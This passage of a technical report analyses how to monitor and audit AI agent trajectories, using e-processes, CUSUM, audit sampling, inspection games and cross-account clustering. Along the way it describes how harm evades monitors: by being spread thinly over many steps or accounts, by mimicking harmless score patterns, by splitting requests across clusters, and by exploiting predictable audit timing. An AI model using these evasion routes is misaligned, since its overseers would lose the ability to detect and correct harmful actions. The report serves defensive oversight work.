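The uncalibrated verifier caught slightly more failures, but only by flagging most of the successes too. It raised an alarm whenever it put the chance of success below 40%, and such a rule doesn't limit false alarms even if the probabilities are accurate. In the paper's example, a verifier whose probabilities are exactly right gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. Even a threshold of 1% would then flag about half of all the successful runs.

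The method in the last row used less than a third of its allowance for false alarms, so its lower catch rate doesn't mean that the raw score is that much worse at separating the runs.

E-valuator also raised alarms earlier. On MATH, with a limit of 30%, it caught failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Stopping runs early on this dataset kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

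These results concern failed tasks rather than attacks. The labels record whether the final answer was correct, and the paper leaves the detection of unsafe runs to future work. An agent that copied a password file and then answered correctly would count as a success, and its run could help to set the threshold. The false-alarm limits are also far too loose for monitoring harm. At a limit of 40%, the company could get 400 false flags a day. The ratio also has to be learned from failed runs, which are common in mathematics tests. The company produces only about 36 harmful trajectories a year and would have to find them first.

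### A simpler rule does about as well

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor uses the maximum rule with a fixed threshold calibrated on labelled examples, so it raises an alarm the first time a verifier's score crosses that threshold. They tested it on mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot, and a set of harmful and harmless single replies.

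E-valuator caught more of the harmful cases in the conversations, while the simple rule caught more in the single replies. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. Both approaches caught nearly all the harmful cases in the single replies, where the verifier had been trained for that task. On the conversations, which used a general-purpose safety model, neither caught 80%. On mathematics, with false alarms limited to 30%, replacing a dedicated verifier with the language model's own confidence in its words cut the catch rate from over 90% to about 50%.

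With the plain 1/α threshold, the learned ratio exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on one model's mathematics solutions at 5% and 10%, the two strictest limits tested. Ville's inequality holds for a true likelihood ratio, but a learned one is only an estimate.

The two papers report different results on speed. Schirmer and colleagues found that the simple rule raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a faulty solution. This may be partly because they averaged only over the cases each monitor caught, which makes a monitor look slower if it also catches difficult cases late in the run. The two papers also used different models and verifiers. Neither includes a test on anything like a 2,000-step agent run, where accumulating evidence should help most. But a company with a good verifier and short runs has little reason to start with the more complicated method.

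### Agents that never finish

An e-process reacts slowly if an agent turns harmful late. In the example with marks, each harmless step lowers the evidence by about 9% on average (on a multiplicative scale). If the agent is harmful from the start, the evidence typically reaches 100 after about 33 steps. If the agent behaves well for 500 steps first, reaching 100 takes about 370 harmful steps, because the evidence has fallen almost to zero. The delay grows with the length of the harmless period, so it can be even longer for an agent that works for months.

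The usual solution is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and returns to zero whenever the sum would become negative. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find the point at which a model's reasoning becomes confident, writes the rule as

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + Z_i),

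where Z_i is the logarithm of the ratio for step i. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold η. Earlier good behaviour can no longer count in the agent's favour, so in the example CUSUM reaches the logarithm of 100 about 33 steps after the harm begins, whenever that is.

But because CUSUM keeps starting afresh, it will eventually raise a false alarm on any harmless stream that goes on for long enough, so its guarantee is about the average time between false alarms. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives the standard results that the average number of harmless steps before a false alarm is at least e^η, and that the delay in detecting a real change is roughly η divided by the average amount each harmful step adds to the sum. In an e-process, a threshold of 100 means that at most 1% of harmless runs ever raise an alarm, but in CUSUM the same threshold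 guarantees only an average of 100 steps between false alarms, which could mean 20,000 false alarms a day for the company.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. At the company's 2 million steps a day, η must be 10.4 to keep false alarms to 60 a day, and CUSUM would detect the harm in the example after about 75 steps. To keep false alarms to one a day, η must be 14.5, which adds only about 30 steps to the delay. With weaker evidence, the delays become impractical. The diffuse attack adds so little per step that CUSUM would need over 8,000 steps to detect it even with η at 10.4, four times the length of the run.

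*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures the average time between false alarms directly instead of relying on a formula. It joins all the clean texts into one stream, runs the detector over it, resetting after each alarm, and divides the number of tokens by the number of alarms. It then sets each detector's threshold to give the same false alarm rate and compares how quickly the detectors respond when a model starts making things up. Replacing a simple score with a better one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. As in the work of Schirmer and colleagues, improving the score helped more than improving how it was accumulated.

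An early alarm is only useful if something acts on it quickly, so a company that leaves its alarms in a queue until the next morning gains nothing from the speed. The system in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms to return an agent to an earlier checkpoint before it delivers its answer.

### Limiting the share of flags that are false

A different kind of guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero if there are no flags. Keeping this rate below 50% roughly means keeping precision above 50%. Statisticians developed the measure for large batches of tests and later extended it to tests that arrive one at a time, such as a stream of trajectories. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) gives clinical trials and anomaly detection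 in data streams as examples, where each decision may trigger a costly follow-up.

Many of these methods start with an allowance of permitted error, use some of it on each test, and regain some whenever a test produces a discovery. *e-GAI* (2025) builds a version of this idea on e-values.

When harm is rare, such methods run out of allowance. One simple rule gives the tth trajectory a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the total, so that the shares add up to 1 however many trajectories arrive. To keep the false discovery rate below 50%, the first trajectory needs an e-value of 4 to count as a discovery. If there have been no discoveries by then, the hundredth needs about 20,000 and the ten-thousandth about 200 million. The company expects only one trajectory in 10,000 to be harmful. Other rules spend the allowance more evenly, but the shares of any finite allowance must eventually shrink over an endless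 stream. The low base rate also limits every rule. As calculated earlier, for half of the company's flags to be true, the threshold would have to be so strict that the monitor caught only one in 3,000 harmful trajectories.

### Which guarantee fits sixty audits a day

The company has a fixed number of audits, so it needs a limit on the number of false flags per day.

| Method | What it limits | What the company gets |
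|---|---|---|
| E-process or calibrated maximum | Share of harmless trajectories ever flagged | At 6%, at most about 60 false flags a day |
| CUSUM | Average number of steps between false alarms | At 33,000 steps, at most about 60 false flags a day |
| Online false discovery rate | Expected share of flags that are false | No limit on the number of flags |

A per-trajectory limit on false alarms is the simplest choice for jobs with a clear end. The company divides the number of false flags it can audit each day by the number of trajectories, so 60 audits for 1,000 trajectories allow a rate of 6%. It has to recalculate the limit as its use of agents grows, since the same 60 audits allow only 3% at 2,000 trajectories a day. Agents that run indefinitely have no trajectories to count, so the company can use CUSUM's average time between false alarms to set the same kind of limit.

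The false discovery rate fits this budget badly. In normal times, it would leave most of the reviewers idle because almost nothing would be flagged. If a faulty update made 300 trajectories harmful in one day, a limit of 50% would allow up to about 600 flags. The false discovery rate would suit a company that acted on flags automatically, such as by suspending accounts, and cared mainly about what share of those actions were justified.

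### When harmless work changes

Each of these guarantees assumes that future harmless runs behave like the ones used to set the threshold. Chen and colleagues state that their assumption rules out systematic shifts between past and future runs. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, call the usual assumption "often too strong for real agent systems", because document collections, software interfaces and users' questions all change.

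In Gao's test on new tasks, one monitor with a 10% limit on false alarms flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, nearly twice the limit. Gao calculated that the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2% if the new cases had come from the same source as the old ones. The method worked as designed, and the rate exceeded the limit because the tasks had changed.

Opoku and Banahene propose giving more weight to past runs that resemble the current work, then checking the effective sample size behind the threshold. This is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the company has 765 harmless runs, but only 40 resemble its new kind of job, and it gives those 40 ten times the weight of the others. The effective sample size is then 268, which is below even the 299 runs needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence, so the company should treat its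 threshold as provisional.

A company could also use an e-process to learn when a model update has altered its monitor. In Li's experiment, this was the test that rarely gave false alarms, and it detected 97% of the changes in the AI judge when it scored chatbot answers and 83% to 100% when it scored summaries. It would not detect a change in the agents' work, because the judge rescores a fixed set of items.

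### Misses and opponents

Limiting false alarms does not limit misses. One of Gao's monitors ranked runs very well, with an AUROC of 0.92. With its threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it raised none on the test's harmless cases, but it also missed all 38 harmful ones.

Ville's inequality doesn't cover the final outcome either. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses an e-process to decide when a model can stop reasoning and give its answer. It warns that the guarantee limits the chance of the signal crossing its threshold by accident, not the chance of a wrong answer.

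One can instead set a threshold to limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues did so on the mathematics problems and got more false alarms. They write that E-valuator can't do this, but its May 2026 revision notes that users can swap the two hypotheses and apply the same method. Either approach needs labelled examples of harm. To establish with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 10% of harmful trajectories, the company would need at least 29 harmful trajectories. At one every ten days, collecting that many would take more than nine months, even if the company found every one. It could stage harmful runs instead, but the guarantee would cover only harm that resembles the staged runs.

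An adaptive opponent can avoid the alarm even while the limit on false alarms holds. If a harmful run produces the same pattern of scores as a harmless one, Ville's inequality applies to it too, so the run has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 and being detected, however long the company watches. Gao lists adaptive attacks as an open problem.

A different problem arises if an opponent was already active when the company set its threshold. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes an e-process for detecting when someone is smuggling a model's weights (the numbers that define it) out through its responses. The guarantee holds only if the mix of prompts, the model, the hardware and the serving software stay the same throughout, and if the server is known to be clean during a starting period. If the server was leaking during that period, the test treats the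 leak as normal.

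## Dividing audits between single steps, whole trajectories and random samples

Even a well-calibrated alarm only flags something for a person to read. The example company's ten reviewers together have 3,600 minutes a day, which they can spend on single steps at 3 minutes each, whole trajectories at 60 minutes each, or work that no monitor flagged. Which option detects the most harm per minute depends on how often reviewers recognise something harmful when they read it. The company and the recognition rates used here are invented.

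### What a day of reviewing buys

In the diffuse attack, one trajectory contains 200 slightly harmful steps. If the reviewers open 1,200 of the day's 2 million steps at random, each step has a 0.06% chance of being audited. The chance that they open at least one of the 200 is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^200, or 11%. But if a reviewer recognises such a step as harmful only 2% of the time, the chance of detection falls to 0.24%.

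In the same time, reviewers could audit 60 trajectories chosen at random, which would give the harmful one a 6% chance of being audited. A reviewer who reads the whole trajectory can see the combined effect of the steps. If reviewers then recognize the harm 70% of the time, the chance of detection is 4.2%, about 17 times as high.

A trajectory audit takes as long as 20 step audits but covers 2,000 steps, so it covers 100 times as many steps per minute, though less carefully. With random selection, auditing single steps is therefore better only if the number of harmful steps, multiplied by the chance of recognising one, exceeds 100 times the chance of recognising the trajectory as harmful. For the diffuse attack, the first figure is 4 and the second is 70, so auditing whole trajectories is better.

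For a concentrated attack, suppose a reviewer recognises the harmful step 90% of the time in a close reading, but only 30% of the time when skimming the run at 1.8 seconds a step. Random trajectory audits still do better than random step audits, though both are poor. The picture changes once the reviewers open the items with the highest suspicion scores instead:

| What the reviewers open in a day | Diffuse attacks found | Concentrated attacks found |
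|---|---|---|
| 1,200 random steps | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 60 random trajectories | 4% | 2% |
| 1,200 highest-scoring steps | 1% | 90% |
| 60 highest-scoring trajectories | 53% | 29% |

(The last row ranks trajectories by the sum rule for the diffuse attack and by the maximum rule for the concentrated one. As before, the diffuse attack raises 200 scores by 0.5 and the concentrated attack raises one by 6.)

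The company can split its audit time between the strategies in the two best cells. At the strict threshold from earlier, the monitor raises about ten false step flags a day, which take 30 minutes to check. Auditing every step flagged at that threshold finds 85% of the concentrated attacks. Spending the remaining 3,570 minutes on more flagged steps would raise that share by only 5 percentage points, whereas spending them on high-scoring trajectories would find about half of the diffuse attacks. But if the scores of harmless steps within a run have a correlation of even 0.01, the share of diffuse attacks found drops to 10%, which is still more than double what random trajectory audits find.

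*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which designs controls for long-lived personal agents, automates this kind of choice. Each type of check has a cost and an estimated strength s. The scheduler tries to maximize 1 − ∏(1 − s) within the budget, first picking the checks that lower log(1 − s) most per unit of cost. The formula assumes that the checks' misses are unrelated. Under that assumption, two checks that each catch half of all harm catch 75% together, but they catch only 50% if both miss the same cases. A reviewer who reads a flagged step and then its trajectory relies on the same log twice, so the true figure is probably in between.

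*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) gives a measured example of diminishing returns when a language model inspects agent runs. On a test set of 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, inspecting every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and used 47,800 tokens per run. When a tuned gate chose which actions to inspect, the model caught 72.8% with 14,600 tokens, and the false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 5.9%. Gated inspection yielded 5 percentage points of detection per thousand tokens, while the additional 33,200 tokens needed to inspect every action yielded about a quarter of a point per thousand. The difference in detection was only seven runs, so its exact size is uncertain.

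Besides a step's score, reviewers can consider how much later work depends on it when deciding what to check first. *BRA-Audit* (2026) deals with systems in which several agents build on one another's output, so an unchecked mistake can spread into everything that follows. It places a limited number of automated checks where they most reduce this accumulated exposure. An output that passes becomes a trusted starting point for later checks, so each choice of what to check changes the value of the others. Human reviewers could apply the same reasoning to a long run by checking an early file that hundreds of later steps read, even if its score is ordinary.

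### One harm in many pieces

Harm can also extend over many trajectories. Suppose that K of them are harmful, that the reviewers audit a random share s of all trajectories, and that they recognise a harmful one with probability r when they open it. They find any given harmful trajectory with probability sr and miss it with probability 1 − sr. If these chances are independent, they miss all K with probability (1 − sr)^K, so they find at least one with probability

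1 − (1 − sr)^K.

If s is 6% and 50 trajectories are harmful, reviewers who recognise every harmful trajectory they open have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 14% if they recognise only 5% of the harmful trajectories they open.

When sr is small, the result is close to s times K times r. Splitting one harmful job into K pieces gives reviewers K chances to find it but makes each piece harder to recognise. The split helps reviewers only if the recognition rate falls by less than a factor of K. In the example, a single harmful trajectory with 70% recognition gave a detection rate of 4.2%. With the job split into 50 pieces, the detection rate is higher than that if reviewers recognise more than 1.4% of the pieces they open. If they recognise only 1%, the detection rate drops to 3%.

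The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise each piece independently, which is optimistic. If the 5% recognition rate instead means that reviewers know only 5% of the forms such harm can take, they would recognise all 50 pieces or none, and detection would be about 5% instead of 14%. Some pieces look harmful only when seen together, and finding those requires pooling evidence from many accounts.

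Since s and r appear only as a product, doubling recognition has the same effect as doubling the staff. Lengthening an audit to two hours halves s, so it helps only if it more than doubles r. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), varies the depth of its audits. According to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, its random research audits go through a return almost line by line, while its ordinary enforcement audits concentrate on specific issues.

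PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling for company accounts, calls the problem behind r nonsampling risk, meaning that an auditor may examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. The wording in force until 15 December 2026 adds that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, which looks optimistic for a reviewer with 1.8 seconds per step.

### What sixty clean audits prove

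Suppose 60 random trajectory audits find nothing. If a share p of all trajectories were harmful, and reviewers recognised every harmful one they opened, the chance of 60 clean audits would be (1 − p)^60. That chance drops to 5% when p reaches 4.9%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of its trajectories are harmful.

The general version is called the rule of three. After n clean audits, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. Accountants' tables contain the same numbers. In McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, a sample of 300 items without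 a deviation gives a limit of 1.0%, and one deviation raises it to 1.6%.

For the company, a 5% limit means there could be up to 50 harmful trajectories a day, so one clean day proves very little. The company guesses that the true rate is one in 10,000. Lowering the limit to that rate would require 30,000 clean audits, which would take up all of the reviewers' time for 500 days.

The result is weaker still if audits miss some harmful trajectories. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical trials to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. To account for missed harm, the limit has to be divided by r, the probability that an audit recognises a harmful trajectory. After 60 clean audits, the limit is 7% if r is 70%, but 97% if r is 5%.

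The limit for the whole deployment doesn't apply to each type of job either. If only six of the 60 audits happened to cover database repairs, the limit for database repairs is 39%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can make an event that nobody observed seem more frequent than it is. A company that ranked its jobs by these limits would put the rarest jobs at the top only because it had audited them least.

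*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises a more basic objection, which is that deliberately cautious figures like these limits can backfire when used in further calculations. It recommends starting from a prior estimate that uses everything already known. If the company put 5% into the precision formula as its base rate, it would conclude that two in three of its stricter monitor's flags were true, whereas its best guess of the base rate implies one in 270. It could instead start from a base rate of one in 10,000 and give that estimate about as much weight as if it had come from 10,000 earlier trajectories. Sixty clean audits would then move the estimate to one in 10,060. This better reflects how little the audits revealed, but nearly all of the answer now comes from the prior.

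### Auditing what the monitor passed over

Reviewers can't tell from flags how much harm the monitor missed. To estimate this without relying on the monitor, they have to review randomly chosen trajectories that it didn't flag, as OpenAI does with its 5% sample.

At the stricter setting, the company's monitor flags about ten trajectories a day, which leaves 50 audits for a random sample of the other 990. Over 100 days, the monitor should flag about four of the ten harmful trajectories. The 5,000 random audits, which take 5,000 hours, will most likely find none of the other six. A clean result would limit the harmful share of unflagged trajectories to 0.06%, or 59 of the 99,000. The monitor's true-positive rate could therefore be as low as about 6%.

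Random audits are much more informative about common harm. If one trajectory in 200 contained careless overreach and the monitor flagged 37% of those, the reviewers would have about 48 audits a day left for the random sample. Over 100 days, these audits would find about 15 missed cases, and the company could estimate the true-positive rate at between roughly 27% and 52%. For rare and deliberate harm, a random sample mainly helps detect a monitor that is failing on a large scale.

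### What financial auditors do with a limited sample

Auditors of public money face the same choice between targeted reviews, which focus on areas where errors are likely, and statistical samples, which support conclusions about the whole population being audited. CIGIE's *Assessing Audit Sampling* (2021), written for US inspectors general, lists the audit budget among the factors in this choice.

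One method, discovery sampling, starts from the rate of error or fraud that would be intolerable. The auditor takes a sample large enough that it is likely to contain at least one case if the true rate is that high. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual from the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example with 500 items and an intolerable error rate of 1%, or five errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the auditors must examine 225 items. They can stop at the first error, because they then know they have a problem and may extend the review to every item.

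The example company could use this method to detect fairly common harm. It produces 5,000 trajectories in five days, and if 1% were harmful, its 300 audits would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one harmful trajectory. The method is impractical at the company's expected rate of one harmful trajectory in 10,000, because reviewers would have to audit 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of opening the harmful one.

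Stratified sampling divides the items into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. Suppose that 100 of the company's 1,000 daily trajectories can change live customer systems, and that 80% of the harm occurs there. If the reviewers spend 50 of their 60 audits on those 100 trajectories and ten on the remaining 900, they have a 40% chance of opening a harmful one. With 70% recognition, detection is 28%, compared with 4.2% for a plain random sample. If the company guesses wrong and harm is equally common in both groups, detection would still be 4.2%. Stratified sampling does worse than random sampling only if harm is more common in the group that the company thought was safe. If all the harm were there, detection would be 0.8%.

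PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could contain an unacceptably large misstatement by itself. It also warns against sampling from the wrong list. An auditor who samples recorded purchases will never find one left out of the books, and has to start from later payments instead. Similarly, a sample of logged trajectories can't reveal work that agents did outside the logs. To find that work, reviewers would need to start from another record, such as the changes made to a customer database, and check that each change has a matching trajectory.

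According to GAO, an auditor may want a sample to be representative of the whole, find as many errors as possible, cover the items of highest value, and be unpredictable to managers. No single sample can be the best at all four, so GAO's compromise is to group items by value and likelihood of error, select at random within each group, and weight the results. Under the split above, each audited trajectory that can change customer systems would count for two trajectories, and each of the other audited trajectories would count for 90.

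### Finding and measuring with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues tested how much an auditor gives up by combining these aims. They treated the IRS's random research audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population of taxpayers. Each method could pick 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and also had to estimate the average amount of under-reported tax. Three of the methods they compared were:

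| Method | Under-reported tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Random, weighted by risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The weighted method groups returns by predicted risk, picks riskier groups more often, and then draws returns at random within the chosen group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so a return with a 1-in-50 chance can count as 50 returns in the estimate. This method found almost as much money as pure targeting and removed nearly all of the bias, but its estimate varied twice as much between trials as the estimate from plain random audits.

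The company can copy the method but shouldn't expect the same accuracy. Almost half of the random tax audits found at least $200, whereas one in 10,000 of the company's trajectories is harmful. Its estimate of harm would depend on finding one or two harmful trajectories, and a single one found among the low-risk trajectories could make the estimate several times higher. The tax experiment also used returns that had already been filed, so people couldn't change their returns in response to how the auditors chose which ones to check.

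### When the other side knows the rule

The theory of inspection games deals with people who respond to inspection. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, while the other side may interfere to make detection less likely. The examples were weapons from an assembly line and seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

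von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains and extends Dresher's model. The inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The other side sees each visit, so it always knows how many are left, and it wants to commit a violation in a period without one. Say there is one inspection for three periods. If the inspector always comes in the first period, the violator waits for the second. The inspector does best to come in the first period with probability 1/3, failing that in the second with probability 1/2, and otherwise in the third. All three periods are then equally likely, and no choice of timing gives the violator more than a two-in-three chance.

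More generally, if a caught violator loses only the gain it hoped for, the inspector should make every possible set of m of the n periods equally likely to be inspected, and will catch a single violation with probability m/n. For 60 audits among 1,000 trajectories, this is 6%. Random selection doesn't raise the average chance of an audit, but it prevents an opponent from knowing that any particular trajectory will go unaudited. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* randomises its checks for this reason, on the view that a predictable audit is worthless against an agent that games the system.

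The chance of an audit needn't be the same for every trajectory. Suppose an opponent gains 1.5 times as much from harm in the 100 trajectories that can change customer systems as from harm in the other 900. If an audit has a 70% chance of recognizing harm, the company should use about 48 of its 60 audits on the first group. The opponent then does equally well in either group, whereas any other split would make one group a better target.

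The company also doesn't need to keep the odds secret. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, show that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. In von Stengel's version, the inspector commits to a random schedule, for example by using a roulette wheel. The other side then obeys the rules until no inspections remain, then breaks them. A company that used up a fixed daily quota by mid-afternoon would therefore leave the evening unguarded. It could instead give every trajectory an independent 6% chance of an audit, but the number of audits would then vary between about 45 and 75 on most days.

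These results overstate the inspector's success, because the model assumes that an inspection always catches a violation that coincides with it. Von Stengel leaves false alarms and missed violations to other work. If inspections recognize only 70% of such violations, the company's chance of catching one falls from 6% to 4.2%, and a calculating opponent would be deterred only if the penalty were at least 23 times the gain. If they recognize 5%, the chance falls to 0.3%, however unpredictable the schedule is.

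A more serious objection to random audits is that most of the harm companies have reported so far looks like overreach, such as deleting the wrong job, by careless agents that aren't trying to evade audits. Random selection wastes time against such agents. If one trajectory in 200 contains overreach, the company's looser monitor setting puts about three of the day's five cases among the trajectories the reviewers can open. Sixty random audits a day would include about one case every three days.

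Some audits should still be random, though the objection is right about where most of the hours should go. The company needs random audits to estimate what its monitor misses, whether or not it has an opponent. They also prevent an opponent from knowing that any trajectory will escape an audit. The company can't be sure in advance whether the harm it faces is deliberate or accidental. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether each misstatement came from fraud, carelessness or a misunderstanding, and says that fraud normally calls for a wider inquiry than an error does. A company that found one deliberate attack would have similar reason to change how it divides its audits.

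### How the shares should move

The company could reasonably start by auditing 20 flagged steps, 47 flagged trajectories and 12 random trajectories a day, which together take exactly 3,600 minutes. Under the assumptions above, auditing the flagged steps alone finds 86% of concentrated attacks, and the trajectory audits find 50% of diffuse ones. Using the 12 random audits on flagged trajectories instead would raise the share of diffuse attacks found by only about 2 percentage points.

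If the company mainly fears a single destructive act, it should check every flagged step before anything else. These checks take little time, and beyond a certain point more audits hardly help. Faster review would help more, because a destructive act does its damage at once.

When harm builds up within a run, audit hours should go to high-scoring trajectories, and perhaps to fewer, longer audits if the extra time makes harm sufficiently easier to recognize. The case for following the scores weakens as they become less reliable at separating harmful runs from harmless ones. If harmful runs score no higher, auditing flagged runs will find no more harm than auditing a random sample.

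Against a capable opponent, more of the audits should be random, with sampling weighted towards the jobs where harm would be worst. If the opponent could keep its scores below those of ordinary work, auditing the flagged queue would catch none of its harmful trajectories, and the 12 random audits would catch 0.8% of them. Making all 60 audits random would raise that to 4.2%, but would miss most of the ordinary overreach that the flagged queue would have caught.

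Random audits are also a better choice when harm is spread over many trajectories, provided that reviewers can recognise the pieces. The company can test this before it reallocates any audit hours, by mixing staged examples into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they recognise. If they recognise half, 12 random audits a day would have a 26% chance of finding at least one of 50 harmful trajectories. If they recognise one in a hundred, even 60 random audits would have only a 3% chance.

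## Patterns visible only across many trajectories

If every piece of a harmful job is innocent by itself, the company could review all 1,000 of its daily trajectories perfectly and still find nothing. A leak of patient data like the one described earlier could be split between two runs a week apart, and a reviewer would be right to pass each run.

Deployment-level auditing examines groups of trajectories that share a user, task or target (such as a customer database), or that have similar content. The reviewer checks whether the trajectories together do something that no single one does.

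According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models on its answers. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is an ordinary request. The pattern became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a larger case, with 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Repetition on that scale is fairly easy to notice, but a job split into ten pieces is harder to notice because it leaves only ten traces.

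### Clustering requests from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor for harmful tasks that someone has split over several user accounts. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught such attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds. Their monitor handles each new request in four stages:

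1. An ordinary monitor gives the request, together with its conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
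4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. If the k highest scores add up to more than a threshold, and enough requests have passed a minimum score, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

A fairly high score on the new request also triggers this joint reading. Adding up the k highest scores is a compromise between the maximum rule, which uses only the highest score (k = 1), and the sum rule, which adds all of them. The language model is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one. The extra work adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

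Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in recorded harmless traffic from coding and web agents. They use "campaign" to mean all the conversations that serve one harmful task.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Clustering | 66% | 1.5% |
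| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |

With a looser threshold at 100 to one, the clustering monitor caught 85% of campaigns and refused 4.3% of harmless conversations. At the same catch rate, the standard monitor refused 9.0% of harmless conversations.

The two percentages in each row have different units. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so large campaigns give the monitor many chances to catch them. A monitor that refused 1.5% of conversations at random would catch 14% of campaigns with ten conversations. The gap between the two monitors' catch rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

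Six people who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months. They found that related requests could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory and caused false positives. The final design, which produced the figures above, looks at several related clusters at once. It also caught many ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people reuse the same wording across accounts. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

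### An inventory for each user

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) groups sessions by user and checks whether the user has collected the parts of a known attack. Experts first list the parts each attack requires. For phishing, the list might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the agent's outputs and identifies any listed parts they contain. The system adds those parts to the user's inventory and flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of any list.

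Isak and Dressman ignore the user's requests because people can easily disguise their reasons for asking. They also avoid compressing the history into a summary, since nobody knows which harmless-looking part will matter later.

On 336 test cases, Magnet caught 75% of the attacks. A detector that judged each session alone caught 45%, and one that judged the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and the inventory added only three percentage points.

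The test set was balanced between harmful and harmless cases. If the split was exactly even, the published scores imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless cases. At that rate, if one user in 10,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 480 would be correct.

An inventory that never shrinks also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose each session by an innocent user has an independent 0.1% chance of producing each of the five items on a list. The chance that the user has produced all five is below one in 100,000 after 100 sessions, but rises to about 10% after 1,000. A company that uses agents heavily would need to let old entries expire, and would then miss attacks that take longer than the expiry period.

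Magnet can connect a login form with an email template even though the two texts look nothing alike, whereas a clustering monitor might put them in different clusters. But Magnet detects only attacks that an expert has listed, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses only one user ID. The clustering monitor doesn't depend on either condition.

### Which accounts took part

A company may see that something is wrong in the aggregate without knowing who is responsible. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, study this problem in product reviews, where groups of accounts can push up an item's rating. They first compare an item's ratings in a given period with its usual ratings, without looking at who wrote them. They then subtract the average difference that chance alone would produce, so that ordinary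 periods add up to about zero. Finally, they give each account the total of these adjusted differences for all the periods in which it took part.

An account that appears in one distorted period may be a bystander, but repeated appearances are harder to explain that way. Deciding what counts as evidence before looking at accounts also avoids circular reasoning, in which an investigator uses the same behaviour to define the anomaly and to pick the culprits.

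Guo and colleagues planted invented accounts in historical Amazon reviews. Each planted account was active on eight items and had a twin with the same history but unmanipulated ratings. The planted account had the higher score in 74% of pairs. In a separate comparison with real reviewers, the score was no better than guessing when each planted account took part only once, so the method can't identify accounts that people use once and discard.

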